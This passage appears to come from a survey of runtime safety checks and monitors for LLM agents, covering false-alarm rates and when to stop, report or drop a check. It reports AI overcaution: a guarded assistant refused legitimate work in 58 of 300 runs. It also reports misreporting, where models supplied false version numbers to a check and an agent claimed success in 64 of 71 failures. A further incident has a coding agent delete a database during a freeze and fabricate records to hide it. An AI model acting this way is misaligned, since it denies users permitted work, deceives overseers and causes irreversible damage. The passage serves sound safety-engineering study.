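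They found a subtler flaw in the second kind of check. Each record has a version number that goes up when the record changes, and some programs let the model report which version it read. Models sometimes reported a different number, which could match the new version, and 4.9 percent of decisions then led to unsafe changes. No decisions did when the program stored the number itself, so a check should not depend on a value supplied by the model it is checking.

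An exact check can also miss many faults. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested rules that decide whether a coding agent may write to a file. After some repairs, the rules stopped all 87 faults in Zabolotnii's own collection. Another company's model then wrote new cases without seeing the code. The rules missed 16 of the 62 faults they should have caught, including passwords hidden inside web addresses, so *d*, the share of faults caught, was about 0.74. They also refused 1 of the 45 sound changes. The drop in faults caught shows how misleading it is to measure a check on the cases used to improve it.

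Zabolotnii also examined how to combine several checks. A vendor's example adds up weighted risk scores and blocks an action when the total reaches 0.6. Password requests have a weight of 0.45, so a message that is 85 percent likely to be one scores only 0.38 and gets through if nothing else about it looks suspicious. Letting each serious check block the action by itself avoids this, but false alarms then add up, as they did in the run with 50 checks.

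False alarms are often the main difficulty when a check needs judgment. If 20 of every 1,000 references are invented, the best independent checker that Kim and colleagues tested would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag 49 genuine ones, so only about 16 percent of its alarms would be right. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39 to 58 percent of the alarms from widely used agent-safety monitors were for safe runs.

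*AgentGuard* (2026) added rules learned from past misbehaviour to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The assistant then handled 63 percent of harmful steps correctly, up from 25 percent. But it also refused legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs, and the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 49 to 42 percent.

### Reporting without stopping

Many broken rules do no harm, which is a strong reason to report a failure and carry on. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs of agents doing customer support for a phone company. The benchmark's own test, which mainly checks the outcome, failed 231 runs. A checker that compared each run with the company's rules raised the number of failures to 391, so 160 runs had passed the benchmark's test even though the agent broke a rule.

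Some of those violations were serious. In one run, the agent restored a customer's line after reading that the contract had ended. Others were probably trivial. In a related set of runs, Xiao and colleagues found that 97 to 99 percent of the successful runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn. A check that stopped the program at each violation would have prevented nearly all of those successes.

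Stopping can also hurt people. Zabolotnii, who favours refusing an action when a check fails or gives no answer, acknowledges that refusal can delay medical care or deny someone a service. Torvalds kept the Linux kernel running for a similar reason.

But a log entry can't undo an action. In skyvern, the policy engine correctly denied a click, but the browser clicked anyway. Reporting is enough when somebody can reverse the action later and will read the report in time. When neither is true, as with a payment to a stranger, the program should refuse to act.

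But a refusal need not end the program. ContrAgent blocked one action at a time, and the agent still completed almost as many permitted tasks as it had without rules. Blocking a single action therefore makes *S* much smaller than it was for a crash. A Linux programmer gets roughly the same effect by putting a `return` next to a warning. As Huang points out, though, a program that can only refuse actions can't enforce a rule that requires one, such as running a diagnostic test after every repair. Such a rule needs a check at the end of the run.

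A program can also respond to an alarm by getting help. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for an agent that uses a desktop computer. The monitor checks for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or phrases like "going in circles", adds up the evidence during the run, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The researchers used successful runs to choose a threshold that limits false alarms over a whole run, so the risk does not build up as it would with 50 separate checks. The monitor caught 42.3 percent of failures, with false alarms in 6.6 percent of successful runs. When a stronger model made a new plan after an alarm, the number of tasks completed in full rose from 290 to 305 out of 361.

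Even such a weak alarm can justify stopping if failures are common, and this agent failed on about 20 percent of its tasks. With the measured rates, and ignoring the small overhead of running the monitor, the rule favours stopping whenever an unnoticed failure does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a stop.

### Dropping checks as models improve

The best evidence for removing checks comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In its account of building long-running applications, one copy of the model wrote programs and a second tested each one by clicking through it like a user. With Claude Opus 4.5, the tester found real faults throughout the work. With Opus 4.6, it became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the newer model handled reliably by itself, though it still helped with the hardest parts. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to keep asking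 what they can stop doing, because the software around a model contains assumptions about its weaknesses that go out of date.

The cost rule supports this advice for judges. In the example with a $50 loss, the judge costs more than it saves once fewer than about one reply in 1,500 is bad. But an exact check with no false alarms and almost no running cost remains worthwhile as long as bad replies sometimes occur and cost more than a stop. People may also give a better model more dangerous work, which raises *L* while *p* falls. Anthropic itself suggests asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, and checking that a file hasn't changed before the model overwrites it.

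Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, go further and argue that no improvement in the model can replace checks at run time. They collected 52 incidents, including one in which a coding agent deleted a database during a ban on changes and invented records to hide it. Requiring a person to approve every deletion would not have depended on the model's judgment. But a collection of failures can't show how often such rules would block good work, so it supports keeping some checks rather than all of them.

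Ng and colleagues also want programs to require evidence, such as a fresh test run, before they treat an agent's task as finished. They found this requirement documented in only 2 of 12 public systems. Even a capable model may need this check. The agent that Kumar and colleagues studied scored above the human reference on average, yet it reported success in 64 of its 71 failures. Hoare's worry about wrong results that look right applies to these false reports.

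Before dropping a check, a team has to measure the effect on tasks it did not use to tune the system. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed checks from two agents built on small models. With the 9-billion-parameter model, development scores barely changed. With the 4-billion-parameter model, removing the final check before the agent could finish made no difference on the development tasks, but the share of new tasks on which the agent delivered a result fell from 88 to 73 percent.
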